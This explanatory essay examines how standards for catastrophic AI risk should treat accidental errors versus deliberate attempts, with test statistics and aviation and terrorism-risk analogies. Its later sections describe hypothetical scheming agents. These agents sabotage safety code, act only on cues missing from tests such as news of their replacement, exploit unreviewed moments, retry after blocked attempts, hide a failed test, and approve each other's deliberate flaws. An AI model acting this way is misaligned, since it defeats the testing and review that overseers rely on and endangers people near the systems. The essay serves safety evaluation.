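# Telling accidental errors from deliberate attempts in standards for catastrophic AI risk

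## Accidental errors, deliberate attempts and the standards they face

A standard for catastrophic AI risk is a rule for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use where its failure could kill many people or do comparable, irreversible harm. Developers write such rules for their own products, governments write them into law, and evaluators apply them when they test AI systems. Standards for machines usually set a tolerable failure rate, such as how many times a valve may stick in a million operations. AI systems complicate this because they can do harm in two different ways. A system may make a mistake, much as a valve sticks, or it may choose a harmful action because that action advances a goal it is pursuing, which is closer to sabotage. The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI models acted against real systems during tests of their hacking ability.

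Two hypothetical agents maintain the software of a chemical plant. Once in every million runs, each deletes the program that shuts the reactor down when the pressure gets too high. The misreading agent is assigned to delete an old copy of that program. The live copy is in a folder with almost the same name, and if the agent misreads the file path, it deletes the live copy instead. The purposeful agent is assigned to keep output up, and it has clear notes on what the shutdown program is for. The program almost never gets in its way, but when a shutdown is about to spoil the day's output, the agent works out that production would continue without the program and deletes it.

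An inspector who counts deletions gets a rate of one in a million for both the misreading agent and the purposeful one. There is at least one reason to hesitate before letting that number decide both cases. If the plant renames a folder so that the two names no longer look alike, the misreading agent stops deleting the live program, but the purposeful agent would look the program up under its new name and still delete it.

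### How a system comes to do something once in a million runs

Both agents run on language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same prompt can lead to different text, and so to different actions.

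A model's responses to the same question can vary widely. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. When asked about being disconnected, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. To measure this variation, they split a model's error into two parts, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same direction every time, and variance is the inconsistency between samples. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model repeats the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

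Hägele and colleagues liken high-variance failures to industrial accidents and high-bias failures to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This distinction only loosely matches the one between the two agents at the chemical plant. An agent might misread the same path on every run, which would be pure bias even though the error served no aim. A purposeful agent might think of deleting the program in only one sample out of fifty, so its behavior would look inconsistent. How much outcomes vary is therefore separate from whether the harm served an aim, although the variation can be evidence of whether it did.

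An agent here is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. A single run can contain hundreds of these steps, and an early mistake, such as a wrong note about which folder is live, can cause an accidental deletion much later.

Developers also run many copies of one model at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, counts this among the benefits of advanced AI, since many copies could work on an important problem side by side. Running many copies also multiplies *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a failure could occur. If ten thousand copies each complete a hundred runs a day, they complete a million runs in total, and either of the two agents would delete a shutdown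 program about once a day. Because the copies are alike, circumstances that lead one to delete the program deliberately can lead the others to do so too.

### Errors, attempts and the ground between them

An *accidental error* is a harmful action that the system did not aim to take, caused by something like a slip, a false belief or a misread instruction. A *deliberate attempt* is a harmful action that the system selects because it serves a goal the system is pursuing, with the relevant facts represented inside the system. The purposeful agent meets both parts of the second definition, because the deletion keeps output up and the agent has the information about what the program protects.

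In writing on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, this distinction goes back to Paul Christiano's definition of "aligned" in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but still makes mistakes, such as misunderstanding an instruction or failing to see that an action has a bad side effect. An assistant who buys apples in the false belief that the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the operator wanted. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used a more specific name for this property, "intent alignment".

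Under this definition, the misreading agent can be perfectly aligned and still wreck the plant, because the definition classifies failures by motive, regardless of how much damage they do.

It is fair to object that a language model may have no motives at all, and Christiano conceded that it is unclear how to apply "intention" or "motive" to an AI system. He rejected the idea that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded, arguing by analogy that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it is wrong to say that a human has an incentive to maximise it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, calls agents goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It does not claim that they want or fear anything as a person does. The definition of a deliberate attempt requires little more than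 goal-orientation in this sense. The agent must also have information about the harm, since an agent could drift reliably towards a harmful result without any.

Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a *mistake*, it does not know that its outputs will have harmful consequences. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, having no information that the line needs maintenance. Their notion of knowing is very broad. It covers any factor in the system or its training process from which the system could in principle predict the harm, including factors that the model cannot put into words. Misalignment in this sense therefore includes many cases that are not deliberate attempts, such as a loan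 model with a trained-in bias against a minority group, even if nothing in the model aims at unfair decisions.

Some conduct falls between error and attempt. Suppose an agent needs disk space, sees a warning that a folder may hold live safety software, and empties the folder without looking. This is a *reckless action*, one that a system takes in pursuit of a task despite signs that it may cause serious harm, without harm being the goal. Losing the safety software does nothing for the task here, since emptying any folder of the same size would have freed as much space. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes recklessness in criminal law as a conscious decision to take an unreasonable risk, and points to the two-part test in the US Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. The actor must actually have been aware of the risk, and the risk must have been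 unacceptable by an external standard, the conduct of a law-abiding person in the same situation.

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay, objects that calling an AI disaster an accident absolves the developers, who should have seen it coming. Several readers replied that the word implies nothing of the kind. One pointed out that the 1979 reactor failure in Pennsylvania is still called the Three Mile Island accident, although the official commission assigned plenty of blame. The objection is a sound warning about how people hear the word, but whether an error is accidental depends on what the AI system did. A company that lets an agent loose among folders with similar names may be grossly negligent, but the agent's deletion is still an accidental error.

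### What a standard can ask for

A *catastrophic action* is an action by an AI system that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable irreversible harm, even if the system takes it only once. Deleting the shutdown program counts as one even if the pressure does not rise that day.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under control, uses "catastrophic" as a technical term for an action that is "unacceptably bad even if it happens very rarely". Good behaviour on every other occasion does not make up for a single such action, and the developer may have no chance to learn after the first one. In low-stakes work, by contrast, no small number of decisions can do much damage, so the developer can train the model on its failures as they occur and improve its average performance.

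Shlegeris's definition, like the count of deletions, does not distinguish between causes, so it covers rare misreadings as well as rare deliberate attempts. It also does not specify how rare is rare enough, and standards differ on this. A *rate-based standard* accepts a system if the estimated frequency of a failure stays below a stated number. A *zero-tolerance standard* fails a system after one confirmed occurrence, which may well happen in a test on a simulated plant where nobody can get hurt. Some risk remains under zero tolerance because a system passes if no one has caught it yet, and much depends on what an evaluator accepts as confirmation.

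### Whether one number should judge both agents

Some safety engineers would set a separate probability limit for each kind of failure. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They draft a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, meaning a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allot half of that probability, 1 in 20,000, to harm from human malice. They split the other half evenly between harm from mistakes and harm from *scheming*, the covert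 and intentional pursuit of an objective at odds with the company's intentions, at 1 in 40,000 each.

The best argument for counting accidental errors and deliberate attempts together is that whoever signs off on the agent needs to know the total risk, and leaving scheming out of the total treats its risk as zero. Some protections also work against both. For example, a hard physical limit on a robot's movements holds whether the faulty code was a mistake or sabotage.

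The RobotCorp figures are allowed limits, not measurements. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of a derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target as an open problem in the case, and RobotCorp has not yet gathered most of the evidence. The target also limits harm, so an attempt that the company's code checks block would not count against it, but would fail the agent under a zero-tolerance standard for attempts.

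Others would set acceptable rates for errors but not for deliberate attempts. A system that misreads a path does so whether or not anyone is watching, so a long run of tests gives a fair estimate of how often this will happen in use. A system with an aim may behave differently when tested. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that catastrophic behaviour can survive safety training if an intelligent system purposefully avoids it when it suspects that it is in training. On this view, an evaluator also learns far more from one confirmed attempt than from one confirmed error, because everybody already knew that the system makes errors.

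Much of the support for this position comes from Shah and colleagues, who argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones when there is no adversary, whereas in misalignment the AI is itself the adversary. They still see limits to what a good test record can justify. Where a few wrong actions could do severe harm, their options include not using AI at all and having a system check the AI's decisions before they are carried out. Nuclear regulation offers a limited precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 reactor safety goals apply to accidents and do not address sabotage. They also leave out worker protection and routine operation, so the omission of sabotage shows only that a regulator can draw the boundary there. The Alignment Research Center treats the possibility of evasive systems as a reason to find better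 ways to estimate the frequency of catastrophic behaviour, rather than to abandon such estimates.

A third camp holds that an agent's purpose should make no difference. The strongest statement of this view comes from law, in Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which starts from the premise that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape liability by giving a job to a machine. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold AI agents, and through them the people and firms that build and deploy them, to objective standards such as reasonable care or strict liability. Where a legal rule requires intention, they would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did. The law considers a human defendant's state of mind partly to protect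 liberty, because people who fear punishment for honest errors will hold back from valuable speech and action, but a program has no liberty to protect.

That position rules out treating the two agents differently, but it does not determine how strict the common standard should be. An evaluator could allow both agents their one deletion in a million or fail them both. The position also concerns who is responsible for a harm, while an evaluator must also predict the next one. The renamed folder suggests that the reason for a deletion can matter to that prediction even if it has no bearing on the damages owed.

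Some lawyers do not accept the premise either. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous agents held on to goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors that courts could use to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person.

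## Setting an acceptable rate for accidental errors

Of the two agents, the misreading one is easier to set a standard for, because engineers have long experience with machines that fail by accident. They decide how much harm they will tolerate, derive a failure rate from that, and calculate how many tests would demonstrate that rate. The target for RobotCorp, a robot maker invented by Barrett and colleagues, can serve as a starting figure. It allows a 1 in 40,000 chance that the mistakes of the company's coding agent will cause unacceptable harm.

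The target covers three months of the agent's work, but it includes harm over the whole life of the robots that carry the agent's code. An error in the first week would count even if it injured people years later. The three months also cover any updates to the agent, and each new version must pass the checks again before RobotCorp lets it merge code into the company's products.

Barrett and colleagues add up the allowances for malice, mistakes and scheming, so they want each harm to fall under exactly one heading. When a harm has several causes, they assign it to the dominant one. The agent might break a robot's emergency stop by mistake, notice, and hide the failed test so that its work will be accepted. Neither the mistake nor the concealment would have hurt anyone alone, and it is hard to say which was dominant. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried their rule on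 such hybrid cases. Counting the broken emergency stop twice would be fairly harmless, since it would only make the total risk look too high. It would be worse if the people studying mistakes and the people studying scheming each left it to the other, which could easily happen because Barrett and colleagues leave mistakes to a separate safety case that they did not write.

The overall 1 in 10,000 target still has no derivation. One way to derive it would be to start from RobotCorp's existing safety case for code written by people and require that the agent's code be no more dangerous. A derivation would also have to consider how many companies use the same target. If a thousand companies had agents exactly at this limit, an unacceptable harm would occur on average about every two and a half years. That rate may be tolerable when the harm is one death or a $10 million loss, but it would be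 far too high for mass casualties.

### From tolerable harm to a number of tests

Suppose RobotCorp's agent takes a million actions in the three months. When the probabilities are this small, the chance of at least one harm is very nearly the number of actions multiplied by the chance of harm per action. The allowed chance of harm per action is therefore

(1/40,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one harmful action in 40 billion.

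Most errors do no harm. A reviewer spots the bug, or the program crashes at once, or a physical stop keeps the robot's arm from swinging too far. If one error in 100,000 leads to harm, the agent can make errors 100,000 times as often as it may cause harm, which gives an allowed error rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.5 errors per million actions. (The million actions and the one in 100,000 are illustrative figures, and do not come from the RobotCorp case.)

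To find out how many tests this takes, suppose the agent has the same probability *p* of making an error in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). The tester wants to know how high *p* could be before a clean record became a 5% fluke:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

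Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* trials less than one time in twenty. For an allowed error rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the tester needs 3 ÷ (2.5 × 10⁻⁶), or 1.2 million, trials without a failure.

Putting the steps together gives

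trials needed ≈ 3 × (actions in use) × (share of errors that lead to harm) ÷ (allowed chance of harm).

If RobotCorp doubles its use of the agent, it has to double the testing. If one error in 100,000 leads to harm, it needs to test 1.2 million actions without an error. If one in 1,000 does, it needs 120 million, and if it cannot show that any errors are harmless, it needs 120 billion. At a hundred actions per run and a dollar per run, testing 1.2 million actions would cost $12,000 and testing 120 billion would cost $1.2 billion.

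The share of errors that lead to harm matters a great deal, and it needs its own evidence. By the same rule of three, RobotCorp would have to plant about 300,000 errors and see none lead to harm before it could claim with 95% confidence that at most one in 100,000 does.

Under a rate-based standard, unlike a zero-tolerance one, an agent can make an error in testing and still pass. With one error allowed, the same statistics require about 1.9 million trials instead of 1.2 million. The error-free test is also stricter than the allowed rate suggests, because an agent that only just meets that rate has a 5% chance of completing 1.2 million trials without an error. To have a 95% chance, its error rate must be nearly sixty times lower than the standard requires.

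### Aviation's one in a billion

The most famous target of this kind comes from aviation. A *catastrophic failure condition* is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and its probability should be on the order of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives two explanations of this figure. In the first, 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which comes to about 10⁷ flight hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. For none of these to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

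The other explanation starts from the accident record. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Dividing that rate among the same 100 failure conditions also gives 10⁻⁹ for each. RobotCorp has no comparable record for AI coding agents.

Regulators do not rely on the number alone. Under the US rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also exempts some equipment from the probability analysis. The chance that a cabin evacuation system will fail when needed depends on too many details of the emergency for anyone to calculate, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

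*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the one-in-a-billion requirement also excludes software faults. Engineers can measure how long a metal part lasts before it wears out, but a flaw in a program is there from the day someone writes it and causes a failure whenever the right combination of inputs occurs. Engineers also cannot design in a safety margin, as they would by making a beam thicker, because software usually has no quantity like load that they can push beyond its normal range.

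Aviation regulators therefore ask developers for evidence that the software is correct. The DO-178B guidelines that Rushby describes, which DO-178C updated in 2012, contain 66 objectives for work such as reviews, tests and records linking each requirement to the code. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure must meet all 66, while software at the lowest of the four graded levels must meet 28. Separate rules cover deliberate interference with aircraft.

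Rushby calls this a conundrum. The failure conditions have tolerable rates, but the software objectives concern only correctness, so it is unclear how meeting more of them shows that failures will be rarer. One answer, which he credits to Bertolini, Littlewood and Strigini, is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. More checking raises that probability. If it is 99%, only the remaining 1% chance that the software is imperfect adds to the expected failure rate.

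Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified, which fits Rushby's earlier observation that most software errors come from incorrect requirements.

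The perfection argument does not apply to the misreading agent, because nobody thinks a language model is free of errors. A failure rate also suits the agent better than it suits flight software, because the model's text is partly random. The agent may misread a path on one run and read it correctly on the next, even when nothing else has changed. It behaves a bit like a valve that sometimes sticks, so it makes sense to ask how often it will fail at a given task.

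### How far testing can go

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to demonstrate the failure rates aviation requires. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, a single test unit will run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before it fails. With 10,000 units, the average wait for the first failure is still 114 years. Testing needs far less time when a system is rarely used but quick to test. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough.

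AI agents fall somewhere in between. Testers can run thousands of copies at once, which is much cheaper than buying thousands of flight computers. But customers can do the same, so the opportunities for errors in use can grow as quickly as the evidence from tests.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that somebody who starts with no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for a period without failures, should expect a 50:50 chance that it will get through another period of the same length. By the same reasoning, 1.2 million clean trials of the coding agent give about a 55% chance that its next million actions will contain no errors. Those odds would be terrible if every error were a catastrophe, but they are good enough for RobotCorp because so few errors are supposed to do harm.

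Littlewood and Strigini show that fixing each error as it is found brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Between the 40th and 130th failures in one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the clean record from before the fix does not fully apply afterwards. Retraining a model to stop it from misreading paths raises the same concern, since it may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

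A developer's good record is a weak substitute for testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds next time, given no other information, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, there is therefore a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will be unsafe. The assumptions are debatable, but it is hard to see how ten successes could justify a figure like 1 in 40,000.

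The rule of three also depends on assumptions, one of which is that the tests resemble real use. If RobotCorp tests the agent on tidy, well-labelled code and then puts it to work on ten years of accumulated patches, the tests measure the error rate for a different job. Even the wording of a task can matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that many models still did noticeably worse on some wordings of the same task. But many of the same agents coped well when a tool stopped responding or the data arrived in a new format.

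The tester also has to notice the errors. If checks catch only half of them, the number of clean trials needed doubles to 2.4 million. A subtle bug in a robot's code might not show up for years, so half may be optimistic.

Another assumption is that testing does not change how often the failures occur. This is reasonable for a misread path, although an agent that recognises a test might read more carefully. The assumption may not hold at all for the purposeful agent.

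### When copies make the same mistake

Independence is the assumption that AI agents are most likely to break, even when all their errors are accidental. Suppose that one customer site in a thousand has two folders with almost the same name. The agent deletes the wrong folder on half of its runs there and never does so anywhere else. Across all sites, that is one error in every 2,000 runs. Now suppose a tester runs the agent 1.2 million times on a replica of one ordinary site, sees no errors, and concludes that the rate is below 2.5 per million runs. The true rate is 200 times that limit. Every run used the same folder names, so together the runs count as only one trial of whether folder names confuse the agent. The tester would need about 3,000 different sites to have a 95% chance of including one with the confusing names.

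Actions within a run depend on each other too, since one wrong note can spoil everything that follows. This dependence is easier to handle, because the tester can count whole runs instead of actions. At a hundred actions per run, RobotCorp's million actions become 10,000 runs. If one faulty run in 100,000 leads to harm, the rule of three then requires 12,000 clean runs, which is the same amount of work as before.

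Software engineers met a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make systems very reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three versions each handle one input per second and fail on one input in a million. The chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they don't.

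Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke.

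Copies of one AI model are much more alike than those 27 programs, because they are the same program. If one copy of RobotCorp's agent writes the code and another reviews it, multiplying their error rates together would be a mistake. Whatever led the first copy to misunderstand the emergency stop may well mislead the second. The reviewer would then receive the errors it is worst at catching, and the share of errors that lead to harm could be far above one in 100,000. Barrett and colleagues plan to check the agent's code with several tools that work in different ways, and measure whether the tools miss the same faults. They warn that the tools will have the same blind spots if the agent helps to build them. The physical limits on the robot are the protection least likely to fail because of the agent's misunderstandings.

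An average error rate also doesn't show how many copies could fail at once. Ten thousand copies of the misreading agent may average one deletion a day, but the deletions are spread out only if the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, such as an update that renames folders everywhere, the same average could mean a thousand deletions on one morning and none for nearly three years. A chemical company might cope with losing one shutdown program a day, but not with losing a thousand at once. A standard for accidental errors should therefore limit how many copies can fail together as well as how often they fail on average, for instance by requiring companies to introduce updates at a few sites at a time.

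### What agent tests measured in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues made one of the more thorough attempts to measure the reliability of AI agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks: general research and file handling, and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures of how consistent the agents were, how well they handled changes, how well they could predict their own failures, and how much harm their errors did.

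The models became much more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable. The consistency measure scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task, or fails on all five, scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on four scores only 0.36. An agent can therefore become more accurate but less consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

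Rabanser and colleagues score harm by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. This resembles the RobotCorp arithmetic, which multiplies the error rate by the chance that an error does harm. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. But one severe violation in a hundred tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as four mild ones. Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it separately.

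These tests are too small to support a claim like RobotCorp's. The customer-service set has 26 tasks after tasks with known errors are removed, so running each task five times gives 130 runs. Even if an agent completed all of them without an error and the runs were independent, the rule of three would only put its error rate below about 1 in 43 runs. RobotCorp needs 1 in 4,000, even on the generous assumption that only one faulty run in 100,000 leads to harm. Tests of this size can identify unreliable agents but not establish that any agent is reliable enough for dangerous work.

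Rabanser and colleagues also leave out whether an agent's goals match its user's. They caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

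## Why a low test rate does not bound deliberate attempts

RobotCorp's agent may make 2.5 accidental errors in a million actions, because only one error in 100,000 is supposed to hurt anyone. Suppose the agent still does something harmful 2.5 times in a million actions, but these are now deliberate attempts, and one in ten succeeds because the agent picks occasions on which harm is possible. The expected number of harms over the three months is

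1,000,000 × (2.5 × 10⁻⁶) × 0.1 = 0.25,

which is 10,000 times the target of 1 in 40,000. The chance of at least one harm is about 22%.

If the share of successes were the only thing that had changed, more testing could make up for it. The allowed rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ attempts per action, and by the rule of three RobotCorp would need 12 billion trials without an attempt. At a cent per action, that would cost $120 million, which a large company could afford. But this calculation assumes that the one-in-ten success rate is a fixed property of the agent and that attempts are as frequent in use as in tests. Both assumptions are doubtful for a system that acts for a reason.

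### Choosing the occasion

Suppose that on ten of the agent's million actions, a bad line of code would get past every check and reach a robot working next to a person. A careless error is equally likely to fall on any of the million actions, so it hits one of those ten once in 100,000 times. An agent that is looking for an opening can do far better, even with imperfect knowledge of the company's defences. If it can narrow the million actions to a hundred promising ones, ten of which are real openings, one attempt in ten will succeed.

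RobotCorp's evidence would not reveal this. The company planted 300,000 errors to show that errors rarely do harm, and it had no reason to plant them where they would do the most damage. Somebody has to play the agent and try to get dangerous code through, knowing what the agent knows about the checks, to find out what share of deliberate attempts would succeed.

Security analysts often estimate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, meaning the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it does. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* that methods built on this formula can misdirect money meant to reduce risk. One problem is that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a code reviewer is away one day in ten, bad code gets through only on those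 days, and an agent makes an attempt one day in ten. Multiplying the averages gives 0.01 successes per day, but if the agent makes its attempts only when the reviewer is away, the true figure is 0.1. At a second site, the reviewer is away one day in five and the agent also makes an attempt one day in ten, but picks its days at random, so it succeeds on 0.02 of days. The formula ranks the second site as twice as risky as the first, even though attempts succeed five times as often at the first.

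Waiting also makes attempts rarer. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. If the chance on a given day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an attacker who strikes at random succeeds half the time. One who waits for a chance of at least 95% strikes about one day in twenty and nearly always succeeds. This patient attacker has a 70% chance of doing nothing during a week-long test. A tester who ranked the two by how often they struck would therefore wrongly pass the patient one.

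### A cue that the tests lack

The agent might make an attempt only when it sees a particular cue, such as a live connection to a robot or a message about plans to replace the agent. Suppose one deployment action in 100,000 carries the cue, no test action does, and the agent makes an attempt whenever it sees the cue. RobotCorp runs its 1.2 million trials, sees no attempts, and concludes with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.5 per million. In deployment, the agent takes a million actions, sees the cue ten times and makes ten attempts. If one in ten succeeds, RobotCorp should expect one harm within three months.

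RobotCorp would learn nothing about this from a billion more trials without the cue. But if the cue had appeared in tests as often as it does in real work, 1.2 million trials would have included about twelve cases on average, and the chance of including none would have been roughly 6 in a million.

Tests of the misreading agent have a similar weakness, since confusing folder names may turn up at only one customer site in a thousand, but the tester can try more sites. A deliberate attempt may depend on a cue that no tester can supply. For example, a company cannot responsibly put a real worker in front of a real robot to see whether its agent will sabotage the code. Yet an agent that means to do harm has a reason to respond to such features, because they are signs that harm is possible. A model that recognises tests can rely on a simpler cue, the absence of any sign that it is being tested.

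### Trying again after a failure

After a check blocks a deliberate attempt, the agent still has its goal and may try again, whereas a blocked accidental error usually leads to no further attempts. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, the agent has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 90% chance in 22. A tester who ends each run at the first blocked attempt will measure only the 10% chance per try, not the chance of success over repeated tries.

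An agent's repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, because it can learn from each failure which check stopped it. It might even attack that check next. Barrett and colleagues note that attacks on the assurance infrastructure, the tools and records meant to show that a system is safe, can be a separate route to harm.

On the other hand, every failure gives people a chance to notice. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *s*, and the company notices a failed try with probability *d* and shuts the agent down at once. If the agent keeps trying until one of these things happens, its chance of success is

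*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

With *s* at 10%, this probability is 10% if the company notices every failure, 18% if it notices half of them, and 69% if it notices one in twenty. So a company that logs a blocked attempt as a success for its safeguards and leaves the agent running loses most of the protection those safeguards gave it. RobotCorp's target counts only harm, so it gives the company no reason to act differently.

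### One choice made by many copies

Copies of an agent can share a goal as easily as a misreading. RobotCorp's 0.25 expected harms could mean a 22% chance of at least one harm, or a 1 in 4,000 chance of a thousand harms. The second case might arise if news of the agent's replacement reached all 10,000 of its runs in the quarter, every run made one attempt in response, and one in ten attempts succeeded. The chance of any harm would be much smaller than 22%, but still ten times what RobotCorp allows. Test runs without the news, however many there were, would not test how the agent responds to it.

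Having copies of a model review each other's code is also less reliable when the flaws may be deliberate. A reviewing copy may miss an accidental flaw because it shares the misunderstanding of the copy that wrote the code, but if the two share a goal, the reviewer may notice a deliberate flaw and approve it anyway.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

Risk analysts argued at length about the same problem after the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first assessment of bioterrorism in 2006. The department ranked 28 pathogens by the number of deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with them. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* explains that the department took its method from nuclear reactor safety. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step towards a disaster.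 The tree had 17 stages, and in 12 of them the terrorists decided what happened next, for example by choosing among eight kinds of target. Experts estimated how likely each option was, and the model multiplied the probabilities along every path.

The National Research Council of the US National Academies set up a committee to review the assessment. In 2008 the committee objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like natural disasters. Terrorists watch defenders and choose whatever best serves their aims, so the probability that they will choose a given attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also wanted to drop a stage that allowed for repeated attacks, because all the model's assumptions and parameter values would change after a first attack. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

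Five members of the committee used the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Experts using this method would have given a small probability to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and another to the choice of planes as a weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The main problem with this calculation is that the terrorists picked the target and the weapon together, as parts of one plan. The small product alone doesn't show a mistake, since it would be correct if an attack really were unlikely. Someone assessing RobotCorp's agent could make the same mistake by multiplying the chance that it picks an unreviewed file by the chance that it picks a day when the robot's physical stop is out of service.

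### Aircraft and nuclear weapons

The aviation rule behind the one-in-a-billion figure is section 25.1309 of the US regulations. The FAA's proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) lists that section among regulations the agency has found "inadequate and inappropriate" for addressing the cybersecurity weaknesses of increasingly connected aircraft. The proposal would require manufacturers of large airplanes, engines and propellers to identify, assess and mitigate the security risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", which include malware. The assessment would cover how severe the effects could be and how likely someone is to exploit a weakness, but the proposed duty to protect the aircraft is not tied to a rate per flight hour.

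The proposal mostly codifies what the FAA has required case by case since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787. In June 2026 the agency was still setting such conditions for individual aircraft, including the Dassault Falcon 900EX, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet*. The proposal is only a partial precedent for treating attempts differently from errors, because the FAA's stated reason for it is that aircraft now connect to more networks, and the agency considers the existing rules good enough for small airplanes and helicopters. A guide from CANSO (2023), the trade body for air navigation services, notes that threat assessment is replacing likelihood in some industries' risk assessments, but the guide is meant to fit cybersecurity into the risk management its members already use.

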